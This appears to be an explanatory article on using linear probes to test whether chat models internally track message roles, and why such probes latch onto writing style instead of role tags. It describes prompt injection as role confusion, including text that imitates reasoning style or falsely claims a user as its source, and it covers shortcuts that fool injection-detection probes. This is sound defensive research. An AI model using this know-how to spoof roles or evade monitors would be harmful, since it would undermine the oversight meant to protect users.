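# Linear Probing of Language Model Activations for Message Role and Speaker Identity

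## How chat models mark who is speaking, and what a linear probe is

Linear probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal state. A researcher runs text through the network, records the vectors it computes, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property of the text from those vectors. If the classifier does well on text outside its training set, the vectors carry information about the property.

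For message roles, the network is a chat model, a large language model trained to hold conversations. The property is the source of each piece of text, which can be the operator of the service, the person typing, the model itself, or an outside program such as a search tool. Chat models are supposed to follow instructions from some of these sources and treat text from others only as information, so it matters whether they distinguish the sources internally. Most of the research dates from 2025 and 2026 and uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a probe needs internal vectors that commercial services do not provide.

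### One stream of tokens

In a short example conversation, an operator has set the rule "Answer in one sentence," and a user asks about the weather in Tokyo. The model calls a weather program, which returns a temperature of 20 degrees and the word "sunny". The model then replies that it is sunny and 20 degrees in Tokyo.

A chat window shows a conversation as separate boxes, but the model receives it as one continuous string. *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) shows the two side by side. Software splits the string into tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and only special tokens among them mark the separate boxes.

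OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its open-weight gpt-oss models under the name "harmony response format". The format mainly uses three special tokens: one opens a message (number 200006 in the vocabulary), one separates the message's header from its content (200008), and one closes the message (200007). Only the special tokens and the headers separate one source from another. The Tokyo stream begins with a standard preamble that gives the date and the model's identity. Next come the opening token, the word "developer", the separator, the operator's rule and the closing token. The user's question follows in the same layout, with "user" as the header. The next two messages have the header "assistant". The first holds the model's reasoning that it needs the weather program, and the second holds the call itself. The program's output follows under a header that gives the program's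 own name, and a last "assistant" message holds the reply.

The role tag consists of the header and the special tokens around it, and the chat template is the full set of rules for placing these tags. Templates differ between model families, but most recent ones distinguish the same five roles.

| Role | Header in the harmony format | What the message holds |
|---|---|---|
| System | "system" for settings, "developer" for instructions | The operator's rules and the list of available tools |
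| User | "user" | Input from the end user, or other data that the application passes in |
| Reasoning | "assistant", with a channel label "analysis" | The model's working before it answers (its chain of thought, or CoT) |
| Assistant | "assistant", with a channel label "final" | The reply that the user reads |
| Tool | The name of the tool | Output from a program, such as a web page or a calculation |

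The first row can mislead anyone comparing models, because in gpt-oss the text that most people call the system prompt is in the developer message, while the message with the header "system" contains little beyond settings. From here on, "system prompt" means the operator's instructions, whichever header they appear under.

A role is the source that someone has assigned to a text, and the assignment can be false. The application sets the role, not the model, and a developer may submit "assistant" messages that no model wrote, as OpenAI (2025) notes in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. Ordinary users cannot set roles this way. Ye and colleagues explain that when someone types a role tag into a commercial chat box, the provider's software may break it into ordinary tokens, so that it no longer works as a tag.

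These roles developed piecemeal. In the GPT-3 era, around 2020, people typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into their prompts by hand, because a model trained on many transcripts would then continue with an answer instead of another question. With ChatGPT, software began inserting these labels as tags. Developers later added a tool role for the results of simple function calls, and it now carries everything an AI agent reads from the outside world. Reasoning got its own role so that a model could work through a problem messily and still give a clean reply.

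### Which role outranks which

Roles also differ in privilege, meaning how much authority their instructions are supposed to have. Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by their source, an idea now generally known as the instruction hierarchy. The first Model Spec (OpenAI, May 2024) also based an instruction's priority on its role.

The October 2025 edition ranks root rules highest, and no message can override them. System messages from OpenAI come next, followed by developer messages, user messages, and finally guidelines, which the context can override implicitly. Assistant messages, tool messages, and text that a user merely quotes have no authority. When instructions conflict, the one from the higher level applies, or the later one if both are at the same level.

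OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026, and again on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* regrouped the guidance around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent, but the ranking did not change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with an earlier one and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. For experiments on roles, it is usually enough to know that system outranks user and user outranks tool.

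OpenAI's guide to the harmony format ranks assistant messages above tool messages, but the Model Spec gives both the lowest rank, zero. For tools, this rank is only a default. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 edition of the Spec clarified that a model may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority when that fits what the user wants. For example, an agent asked to follow an online tutorial has to give the tutorial roughly this kind of authority. Reasoning also has no formal authority, but it is only useful if the model acts on its conclusions.

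The ranking is also a goal rather than a built-in mechanism. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, and that it tries to keep internal token formats out of the document. The template defines the tags, the Model Spec ranks them, and training has to teach the model to apply that ranking to the tags. A tag is one more token in the input, and nothing in the network prevents the model from treating a tool message as a command. Prompt injection attacks exploit this by using text from a low-privilege source, such as a web page, that the model treats as an instruction from a higher-privilege one.

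### How a tag reaches a token far behind it

Chat models of this kind are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. For each token, every layer produces a vector, usually several thousand numbers long. That vector is the token's hidden state at that layer, and researchers also call it an activation. Layers do not rewrite the vector from scratch. In the notation of Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, the update from layer ℓ to the next is

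r(ℓ+1) = r(ℓ) + Δ(ℓ)

where r is the running vector and Δ is whatever the layer adds to it.

The word "sunny" in the weather program's output enters the first layer as the same vector as "sunny" in a user's message. Any difference between the two has to come from other tokens, and it arrives through attention, the part of each layer that moves information between positions. Leaving out some detail, one attention unit adds this to the vector of token *i*:

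Σ a(i, j) · M · h(j), summed over every token *j* up to and including *i*

Here h(j) is the hidden state of token *j*, M is a fixed matrix learned in training, and a(i, j) is a weight that sets how much token *j* contributes to token *i*. If the weight on a tag token is large, a transformed copy of the tag's vector is added to the hidden state of "sunny", whether the tag is three tokens back or three thousand. Information from the tag can also arrive indirectly, when a token near the tag picks it up in one layer and a later token gets it from that token in the next layer.

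Attention in these models only reaches backward, so a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. A closing tag therefore cannot affect the hidden states of the message it closes. Attention may also place little weight on a distant tag. Besides tags, it copies information such as the wording and tone of earlier text, so a hidden state may contain several cues to a role at once.

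### The probe

A linear probe converts one hidden state into a set of probabilities, one for each role:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

The vector h is the hidden state, with *d* numbers in it. W is a table of weights with one row per role and *d* columns, and b holds one extra number per role. Multiplying W by h and adding b gives each role a raw score. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, so the final values are positive and sum to 1. To train the probe, a researcher feeds it hidden states with known roles and adjusts W and b until the correct role gets high probability. The chat model's weights do not change during this training.

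Real hidden states are too long to write out, so suppose *d* is 2 and there are three roles. Let the hidden state of "sunny" be h = (2, 1), and suppose training produced the weights below.

| Role | Weights | b | Raw score for h = (2, 1) | Probability | Raw score for h = (1, 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Assistant | (−1, −1) | 3 | 0 | 0.09 | −1 | 0.02 |
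| Tool | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 3 | 0.87 |

The raw score for user is 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0 = 2, and the other two scores are calculated the same way. The powers of *e* are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of user is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67. The probe would therefore classify the word as user text, which would be wrong if the word came from the weather program. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a hidden state of (1, 3), where tool has by far the highest probability. With these weights, user scores higher than tool exactly when the first number in h is larger than the second. The probe is linear because the border between the two roles is a straight line, or a flat surface when h has thousands of dimensions.

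In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the paper behind the essay quoted earlier, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) train one such probe at each layer, using data in which only the tag varies. For each token, a probe gives five role scores, which are the probabilities that the token's hidden state belongs to each role. They call the score for the reasoning role CoTness, and the scores for the user, assistant and tool roles Userness, Assistantness and Toolness. Below, "Systemness" means the score for the system role.

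A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the values already in the chat model's hidden states. A large network trained on the same states might compute the role from scattered clues, so its success would reveal little about the chat model. Linear probing goes back to Alain and Bengio in 2016 and works on many properties, which Saurez and colleagues attribute to the architecture. Attention moves information through fixed matrices, and the final layer also reads its input through one. They prove that any feature the model reads out this way must occupy the same directions in every context. The proof assumes linear readability, so it cannot settle whether role is such a feature in a given model.

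In one of their experiments, they trained a small transformer on a modular arithmetic problem, with a nonlinear output stage in place of the usual linear one. The transformer got about 95% of answers right, while a linear probe on the same hidden states got about 20%, because the information was in a form that the probe could not extract. The case is artificial, since chat models do have a linear output stage, but it shows that a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing. Some roles are also easier to separate than others. Ye and colleagues found that user and assistant text separated well in every model they tested, while reasoning separated cleanly in fewer of them. Separation was especially good across all the roles in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two gpt-oss models.

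Researchers often use three measures of a probe's success. Accuracy is the share of tokens for which the probe's top choice is correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each role. If there are three roles and 90% of the tokens are tool output, a probe that always predicts "tool" has 90% accuracy but only 33% balanced accuracy. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking.

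### Present, predictive, used

A model's behaviour alone cannot show what it represents about roles. Ye and colleagues point out that earlier studies moved instructions from one role to another and found that the output often stayed the same. That could happen because the model did not represent the change, or because it did but its output did not follow the priority ranking of roles. Probes can help distinguish these two explanations, but only if we keep three claims separate.

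The weakest claim is that role information is *present*, meaning that a probe can recover a token's source from its hidden state. High accuracy on new text supports this claim, unless the probe has only learned that questions tend to come from users.

A stronger claim is that the information is *predictive* of behaviour. Suppose a web page contains the sentence "Send me the password file". If the model obeys more often when that sentence gets a high Userness score, the score predicts obedience. A probe could be almost perfectly accurate and still not predict obedience, for example if the model represents every source correctly but obeys whichever instruction came last. Similarly, a probe could distinguish a system prompt from a user message that contradicts it without predicting which one the model will follow.

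The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information. A correlation between Userness and obedience would not establish this, because a third factor, such as a commanding tone, might raise both. Researchers usually test the claim by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states during a run and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. In the two-dimensional example, adding (−1, 2) changed the probe's reading from "user" to "tool", but that does not show whether the model would stop obeying the sentence.

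## How to build a probe that reads the tag and not the writing style

A role probe can be trained on a chat model's activations from real conversations, with the tags as labels. It would probably be very accurate, but we couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it had learned to read the tag, because much else in a real conversation changes with the speaker. Users ask questions and make typos. Reasoning comes in clipped fragments about what the user wants. Tool output is often code or web text, and the system prompt almost always comes first. Any one feature that separates the training examples is enough, so the probe could rely on question marks, subject matter or distance from the start of the conversation and ignore the tag.

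Ye and colleagues describe tag and style as perfectly correlated in such data. Testing the probe on new conversations does not reveal the problem, because they have the same correlation. To find out whether a model tracks the tag, a researcher has to break the correlation.

### Speaker roles in call-centre transcripts

This difficulty predates chat models. In *What BERT Based Language Models Learn in Spoken Transcripts*, Kumar, Sundararaman and Vepa (2021) probed BERT and RoBERTa, two earlier language models that have no role tags. They trained a linear probe to identify the speaker from the model's representation of a single utterance in a call-centre transcript. For example, "you can cancel anytime" comes from an agent, and "i was told to call back today" from a customer. The main text lists the automated phone menu as a third speaker, but the appendix describes only agents and customers.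 The training set had 10,000 utterances and the test set had 2,000, with equal numbers from each class.

The paper used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Random guessing between two equally common classes gives a macro-F1 of about 50. The table also includes a different task from the paper, detecting whether two people were talking over each other.

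| Input to the classifier | Speaker role | Overlapping speech |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of one to four words, no language model | 79.75 | 60.94 |
| BERT | 79.18 | 80.09 |
| RoBERTa | 78.45 | 81.46 |
| RoBERTa with further training on speech transcripts | 83.98 | 85.15 |

Kumar and colleagues concluded that the models capture the type of speaker to a large extent. But their appendix shows that a classifier given only short runs of words identified speaker role as well as the probes on standard BERT and RoBERTa did. Probes on a model trained on transcripts beat that baseline by only about 4 points. For overlapping speech, the hidden states added about 20 points over the same baseline.

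The study's input contained no tag, so the probe could only infer the speaker from the words. This is not much of a problem for a call-centre tool, which can rely on wording. But a probe trained on tagged chat transcripts could get a similar score in the same way, and its accuracy would not show whether it was using the tag or the wording.

### The same text under five tags

Ye and colleagues removed the correlation between tag and writing style from the probe's training data. For each model they studied, they built a dataset in which the text stays the same and only the tag changes.

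1. They sampled 250 stretches of text, each 1,024 tokens long, from C4 and Dolma3, two large collections of text for training language models. None of it was chat data.
2. They wrapped each stretch in the system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn. This gave 250 × 5 = 1,250 sequences, or about 1.28 million tokens.
3. They ran every sequence through the model and recorded the hidden states of the content tokens. They left out the hidden states of the tag tokens.
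4. At each layer, they trained one multinomial logistic regression, the kind of softmax probe described earlier.
5. They chose the strength of the regularisation by grid search, trying values from 10⁻⁴ to 10³.

Wording and topic cannot help the probe on this dataset. Every text appears exactly once under each role, so for any text *x*

P(role = r | text = x) = 1/5

for all five roles, and a classifier that saw only the words would be right 20% of the time. If one of the texts contains the word "sunny", the dataset holds five hidden states for that occurrence of the word, one per tag. The text before it is identical in all five cases. Any consistent difference between the five vectors has to come from the tag, or from something else that changes along with the tag, such as position.

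Leaving out the tag tokens matters because a probe could recognise a token such as "user" in a header by its embedding, without learning anything about the message that follows. Ye and colleagues leave out everything the template requires to open or close a role, even line breaks, because any part that stayed in the content would reveal the role.

Regularisation penalises large weights. The probe has thousands of weights for each role, enough to fit chance patterns in the 250 texts. A stronger penalty pushes it towards differences that recur across many tokens, but too strong a penalty also stops it from learning the real difference, so researchers try several values.

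### Reasoning inside the assistant's turn

Unlike gpt-oss, many models put reasoning inside the assistant's turn, in a thinking block before the reply. For the reasoning role, Ye and colleagues placed the web text inside this block. For the assistant role, they placed it after a closed block, where the reply would go.

With an empty thinking block, the assistant text would always start the same few tokens after the thinking tag, and the probe could identify the role by that distance. So Ye and colleagues filled the block with random text of varying length and discarded the filler's hidden states. The filler solved one problem and created another, because it pushed the assistant text further into the context than the text of any other role. Hidden states also carry information about position, so the probe could now pick out assistant text simply because it came late. To even this out, they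 added matching filler at the very start of the sequences for the other roles, before the role tag. With 60 tokens of filler, the sequences would look like this:

| Role | Order of the sequence |
|---|---|
| System, user or tool | 60 tokens of filler, role tag, web text |
| Reasoning | 60 tokens of filler, start of assistant turn, start of thinking block, web text |
| Assistant | Start of assistant turn, start of thinking block, 60 tokens of filler, end of thinking block, web text |

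The web text now begins equally far into the context for every role. The one remaining difference is that only assistant text follows a finished thinking block. Real replies also follow one, so the block is arguably part of the assistant role in these models. Still, the probe's Assistantness score measures the combined effect of the tag and the block before it.

### Validation on neutral text and on real conversations

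Ye and colleagues accept a probe only if it accurately identifies the tag on held-out neutral text and also identifies roles in real, unmodified conversations, which it has never seen in training. They add the start-of-text token to these conversations, along with the model's default system prompt if it has one. They reason that a probe that succeeds on the artificial data but fails on real conversations has probably learned a quirk of the artificial data.

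The probes were first tested on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b about growing tomatoes. At the middle layer, the reasoning tokens averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for user tokens and 5% for assistant tokens. User tokens averaged 74% Userness, and assistant tokens averaged 96% Assistantness.

A larger test used the user messages from 200 conversations in two public collections, OpenAssistant and ToxicChat. Each of four models wrote its own replies to them, so the assistant text was in that model's style rather than a human volunteer's or another model's. With correct tags, average scores were high for all four models.

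| Model | Userness of user text | Assistantness of assistant text |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 100.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 92.7% |

The probes clearly transfer from web text to chat, but validating them on correctly tagged conversations reintroduces the confound that the training data removed. Tag and style agree in those conversations, so a probe that responded to either one would pass. Only conversations with wrong or missing tags can separate the two, and when Ye and colleagues tried those, the probes responded strongly to style.

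### Controls, and the shortcuts they catch

Most of the evidence on how such classifiers fail comes from a related task, detecting prompt injections from hidden states. The probe has to separate inputs with an injected instruction from inputs without one, but as with roles, the two groups usually differ in other ways too.

The easiest control is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe, and test it against the true labels. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) reports this control for a web-browsing agent built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. The probe took 107,520 numbers as input for each example and fitted the shuffled training labels perfectly, but its AUC on the test set was 0.492, about what guessing would give. Memorised noise therefore does not explain the AUC of 0.998 that the probe reached on one type of attack when trained on the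 true labels.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019, and Li and colleagues credit them as an inspiration for their own checks. In a control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same throughout the data, and a probe has to learn these labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe that does much better on the real task than on the control task gives better evidence about the model. For roles, a researcher could assign every word to one of the five roles at random. Ye and colleagues cite control tasks but instead check whether the probe's scores line up with tags, style and the success of attacks.

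Neither of these controls detects shortcuts. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to every cue at once, so a probe that relies on prompt length passes as easily as one that relies on the prompt's meaning. Li and colleagues' probe passed but then did badly on further checks.

**Baselines from length and position.** Li and colleagues replayed 80 recorded browsing sessions and placed one injection in each, in a banner on the screenshot, in the text description of the page, or in a tool result. They compared the probe with a logistic regression that used only four numbers: the step, the session length, the prompt length, and the difference in length between the prompt and its clean version.

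| Location of the injection | AUC of the probe | AUC from four numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Banner on the screenshot | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Text description of the page | 0.705 | 1.000 |
| Tool result | 0.771 | 1.000 |

The perfect scores follow from how Li and colleagues built the data. A clean prompt differs from its clean version by zero tokens, and a prompt with added text always differs by more than zero. A deployed monitor couldn't use this baseline because it would have no clean copy to compare with. The baseline's scores don't prove that the probe relied on length, but they do mean that the test can't show whether a probe responds to the text's meaning. When Li and colleagues compared the injections with harmless text of roughly the same length, the probe tended to rank the harmless text higher, with AUCs of 0.355 and 0.362.

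The four numbers did little better than chance on the banner attacks, which made the probe's result there look safer. Li and colleagues then replaced the banner's text with scrambled characters and kept its position, font and colour. The probe separated the scrambled banners from clean pages with an AUC of 0.998, the same as for real attacks, and it could not tell scrambled banners from real ones (0.489). It was somewhat better at telling attacks from harmless instructions in the same kind of banner (0.718), so meaning may play some part, but the study, with 20 test sessions and only five harmless instructions, is too small to show how much.

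That result came from one model on one benchmark, but Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found similar shortcuts in six models that ran as text-only agents. Classifiers using only seven position and length features reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. The four position features alone gave AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86, because the benchmark places its injections at predictable moments.

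**Matched examples.** Kale and Vishwanath also tried to reduce false alarms by adding two kinds of negative example to the training data. For each attack, they took a "clean twin", the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike", a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. Standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the look-alikes. Adding such examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11% in applications that the probe had seen during training. The same type of classifier without the new data still flagged 59% and 95%, so most of the improvement came from the data.

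Each kind of example mainly corrected the shortcut it targeted. Adding only the twins left the probe flagging 89% of look-alikes, while adding only the look-alikes reduced that to 12%. But in unfamiliar applications, the improved probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text at the default threshold, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

The training data for role probes apply this principle about as fully as possible, since every sequence appears in five versions that differ only in the tag. Length and position are the same across versions, so a baseline built on them could not tell the tags apart. This design no longer controls for length and position when someone uses the role scores to predict something else, so the baseline becomes necessary again. Ye and colleagues report token-count and shuffled-label baselines for one such case, predicting which of two conflicting instructions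 a model will follow.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained linear probes on hidden states to distinguish malicious from harmless prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 examples in all. Under ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B. A conventional held-out test set did not reveal this drop (the AUC for Llama was 0.997) because its examples came from the same sources as the training data.

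Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the answer. A classifier correctly named the source dataset 89.1% of the time from the raw hidden states, and 96.6% of the time from features extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into more interpretable parts. Single-class datasets explain only part of the accuracy gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both classes.

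Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that information about the source and about malice lies partly in the same directions. Fomin does not blame the gap on particular shortcuts, because switching off 14 suspicious features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues also started from poor results on unfamiliar data, and their controlled experiments confirmed that the probes had learned superficial patterns instead of harmfulness.

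Testing a role probe trained on web text on real conversations is a kind of unseen-dataset test, and a fairly demanding one. It is still worth repeating on several kinds of conversation, including ones with long tool results, which ordinary chat collections lack.

### What the design cannot rule out

A role probe has to divide 100% among the roles on its list, so it can't indicate that a text has no clear role. In the earlier example with three roles and two-number hidden states, the hidden state (0, 0) gets raw scores of 0 for user, 3 for assistant and 0 for tool. The probability of assistant is then 20.09 / 22.09 = 0.91. This high probability comes entirely from the constant b, because the hidden state contains nothing that points to the assistant.

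The scores also depend on which roles are on the list. If we delete the tool role from that example and keep the other weights the same, the probability of user for "sunny" rises from 0.67 to 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88, even though the chat model hasn't changed. This matters in practice because Ye and colleagues sometimes use a subset of the five roles. In their comparison of four models they put chance at about 33%, which implies three roles. An 85% score may therefore not mean the same thing for two probes with different role lists.

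A harder problem is that the probe is trained on web text and then applied to chat messages, reasoning and attacks. Balanced data ensure that style doesn't help the probe during training, but style can still affect its output afterwards. In the small example, where the larger of the two numbers decides between user and tool, suppose a user tag adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and a chatty style adds (0, −1). These changes are at right angles, so the model could easily represent them separately. But each increases user's lead over tool by exactly 1, so the probe can't distinguish them. If the web texts hardly vary in chattiness, training won't reveal the problem.

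A role probe may respond to style for two reasons. The model may represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" as the same feature, which is how Ye and colleagues interpret their results. Or it may represent them separately, and the probe's weighted sum mixes them. Ye and colleagues partly concede this second possibility in a footnote, where they call the two features the same "up to overlapping linear projections". Training another probe on style alone, with the tag held constant, and comparing the two probes' weights would help decide between the explanations.

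The same uncertainty affects anyone who uses role probes on attacks. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) applied role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They caution that differences in scores between successful and failed attacks may reflect the attacks' wording, length, source or type.

Web text is more natural under some of the five tags than others. Web pages often appear in tool results but presumably almost never in a model's own reasoning. Part of what the probe learns to identify as the reasoning tag could therefore be the model's response to out-of-place text. The genuine reasoning in the tomato conversation is evidence against this explanation, because it scored 85% CoTness even though it was not out of place. But it was also written in the style of reasoning, which could explain the score.

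## What role probes respond to when tag and style disagree

Ye and colleagues tested whether their probes respond to the tag or to the writing style by removing or replacing the tags in finished conversations and leaving the words unchanged. The scores mostly did not follow the new tags, even though only the tag had varied in the probes' training data.

### One conversation with three sets of tags

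The first test reuses the conversation about growing tomatoes, which has two user questions, two passages of reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, and two replies. Ye and colleagues ran it through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with a single pair of user tags around the whole conversation. Each time, they took hidden states from the middle layer and averaged the role scores over each kind of text.

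| Text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | Everything tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 82–83% | 85% |
| User questions | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Replies | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

In the last column, the probe gave the reasoning 2% Userness and the replies 1%, whereas a probe that followed the tag would give every token close to 100%. Removing the tags also had little effect, and the probe still sorted the text into its original roles.

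Differences of a few points in this table are hard to interpret. Userness of the user's questions rises from 74% to 82% in the last column, although the questions are inside user tags in both conditions. The same tokens precede the first question both times, so the rise must come from the second question, which scored higher when its tag was several hundred tokens back than when a new tag came directly before it. That is odd on any account of how tags work, and with only one conversation, it may be noise.

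"Style" here also includes a passage's place in the conversation, as well as its wording. Charles Ye, who comments on the forum LessWrong as charlescye, has said that each version ran in a single forward pass, so every token had the earlier turns as context. A passage right after a question is probably a thought about it or an answer to it, however it is worded. Scrambling the turns would show how much of the score depends on their order.

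### Two hundred conversations on four models

The larger test reused the 200 conversations from the probes' validation. Ye and colleagues wrapped each whole conversation in tool tags, which labeled everything in it as outside data. The table shows the resulting scores beside those for the same text with correct tags.

| Model | Text | Score for original role: correct tag | Score for original role: tool tag | Toolness: correct tag | Toolness: tool tag |
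|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | User | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | User | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | User | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | User | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Assistant | 96.8% | 85.1% | 0.1% | 12.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assistant | 100.0% | 93.4% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | Assistant | 99.8% | 97.6% | 0.1% | 2.2% |
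| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Assistant | 92.7% | 90.4% | 0.5% | 7.2% |

Under the tool tag, user text kept 76 to 88% Userness and assistant text kept 85 to 98% Assistantness. Toolness never reached 20%, although the tag should have pushed it towards 100%.

Every score in the table moved in the direction of the false tag, which lowered Userness by 8 points and Assistantness by 6 on average. The largest drop in Userness was 12 points, in gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-30B-A3B's 75.7% looks like the weakest result for style partly because its baseline was low. Its correctly tagged text scored only 83.6%, so the false tag lowered the score by 8 points. Ye and colleagues call the tags "nearly invisible" for assistant text, which fits Nemotron (a 2-point drop) much better than gpt-oss-20b (12 points).

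### Rewording a passage, or stating who is speaking

Retagging holds the words constant and changes the tag. The opposite experiment holds the tag constant and changes the words.

Some attacks on chat models use text that imitates a more trusted role than the one it arrives in. Ye and colleagues measured 313 such passages in gpt-oss-20b, all inside user messages but written in a style that sounded like reasoning. The passages averaged 79% CoTness and 3% Userness, while the model's genuine reasoning in the same conversations averaged 68% CoTness. When another model reworded the passages as ordinary prose with the same argument, their CoTness fell to 29% and their Userness rose to 63%.

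A finer comparison changed one aspect of the style at a time.

| Change to the passages | CoTness | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | – |
| Pronouns | 75% | 4 |
| The most typical two-word phrase | 65% | 14 |
| The five most typical two-word phrases | 60% | 19 |
| Syntax | 42% | 37 |
| Everything | 20% | 59 |

Syntax mattered most. Turning the clipped fragments into full sentences lowered the score by almost twice as much as replacing the five most typical phrases. Single words still had a surprisingly large effect. In gpt-oss-20b's template, reasoning begins immediately after the tag, so an opening "The" has no space before it and is tokenized differently from "The" in the middle of a line. The version without a space strongly raises CoTness, and the version with a space does not. This may not be a style cue at all, since the missing space comes from the template.

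The last row gives 20% for full rewording, while the full set of 313 gives 29%. The fall is large either way, but its cause is less clear because, as charlescye concedes, rewording changes many things at once. The tag may also have some effect. Once the passages stopped sounding like reasoning, they scored highest for user, the role they were tagged with. Perhaps the user tag had more influence once the competing cue was weaker, or perhaps plain prose resembles what users write. Putting the reworded passages inside reasoning tags would help distinguish these explanations, because their CoTness should recover if the tag was responsible.

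Probe scores were less one-sided on tool results. Across 100 of them, passages in the style of reasoning scored 84% CoTness and 11% Toolness, but requests in the style of a user scored 51% Userness and 33% Toolness. The tag evidently affects the scores more when the text is in a user's style than when it is in the model's own. That makes sense if, as Ye and colleagues say, users have no uniform style.

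The researchers kept one request fixed and placed it in 212 different frames inside a tool result, rather than rewording the request to make it more or less user-like. Some frames stated who was speaking and others gave no hint of a role. The Userness score covered only the tokens of the request, so any change had to come from the text around it. Frames that attributed the request to the user made up 24% of the total and all of the top 5% by Userness. Frames that presented it as tool data or as the assistant's words scored lowest.

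An unsupported claim about a message's role can therefore shift the same score as a real tag. This probably happens through attention, which can carry information from a false label to later tokens just as it does from a real tag. The score for the system role also seems to depend on a token's position in the context.

### The case for a single role feature

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has one internal feature for each role, and that tags and style both activate it. In their plain-language account, Ye and colleagues put this geometrically: tags and style project onto the same linear direction, and style does so more strongly. In symbols, the reading along the direction for a role is roughly

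reading = c + t + s

where c is a constant, t is the contribution of the tag and s is the contribution of the style. When the two conflict, t and s have opposite signs, and the larger one decides the result.

Reasoning style changes the hidden states in some of the same ways as a reasoning tag. The best evidence for this is that the probes sort untagged conversation into the right roles, although they were not trained to do so. The stronger claim that the model has no separate representation of the tag needs more evidence.

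Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, offer an explanation of why a model would end up this way. In ordinary training data, the tag and the content always agree, so a model that goes by content gets the right answer about as often as one that goes by the tag. They built a small transformer on paper that can follow either rule, or a mixture. In simplified form, it calculates

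score = (1 − w) · C + w · r

where a positive score means "user" and a negative one "tool". C measures how much more typical the words are of users than of tools, r is +1 after a user label and −1 after a tool label, and w sets the balance. Suppose a tool result contains text with C = 3. With w = 0.5, the score is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the network treats the text as the user's. With w = 0.8, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and the tag wins. On clean data both settings can give the right role, so training has no strong reason to prefer the second.

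They also trained a two-layer transformer on artificial conversations, first on mostly unlabelled text and then on tagged text in which words and tags agreed. The trained network was almost perfect on clean conversations, but it followed the words when they conflicted with the tag, and it attended mostly to nearby content. The probes suggest the same pattern in gpt-oss-20b, although a two-layer network trained on random vocabulary is very different from a chat model.

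### Overlapping but distinct features

The construction by Edelman and colleagues also shows why the choice between one feature and two may be too simple. Their network stores the content cue and the tag cue in separate coordinates, and only its second layer adds them into a single score. Someone probing that score would find one feature, even though the earlier coordinates hold two. A probe can also make two features look like one, as in the earlier two-number example, where a user tag and a chatty style changed different numbers but raised the same score.

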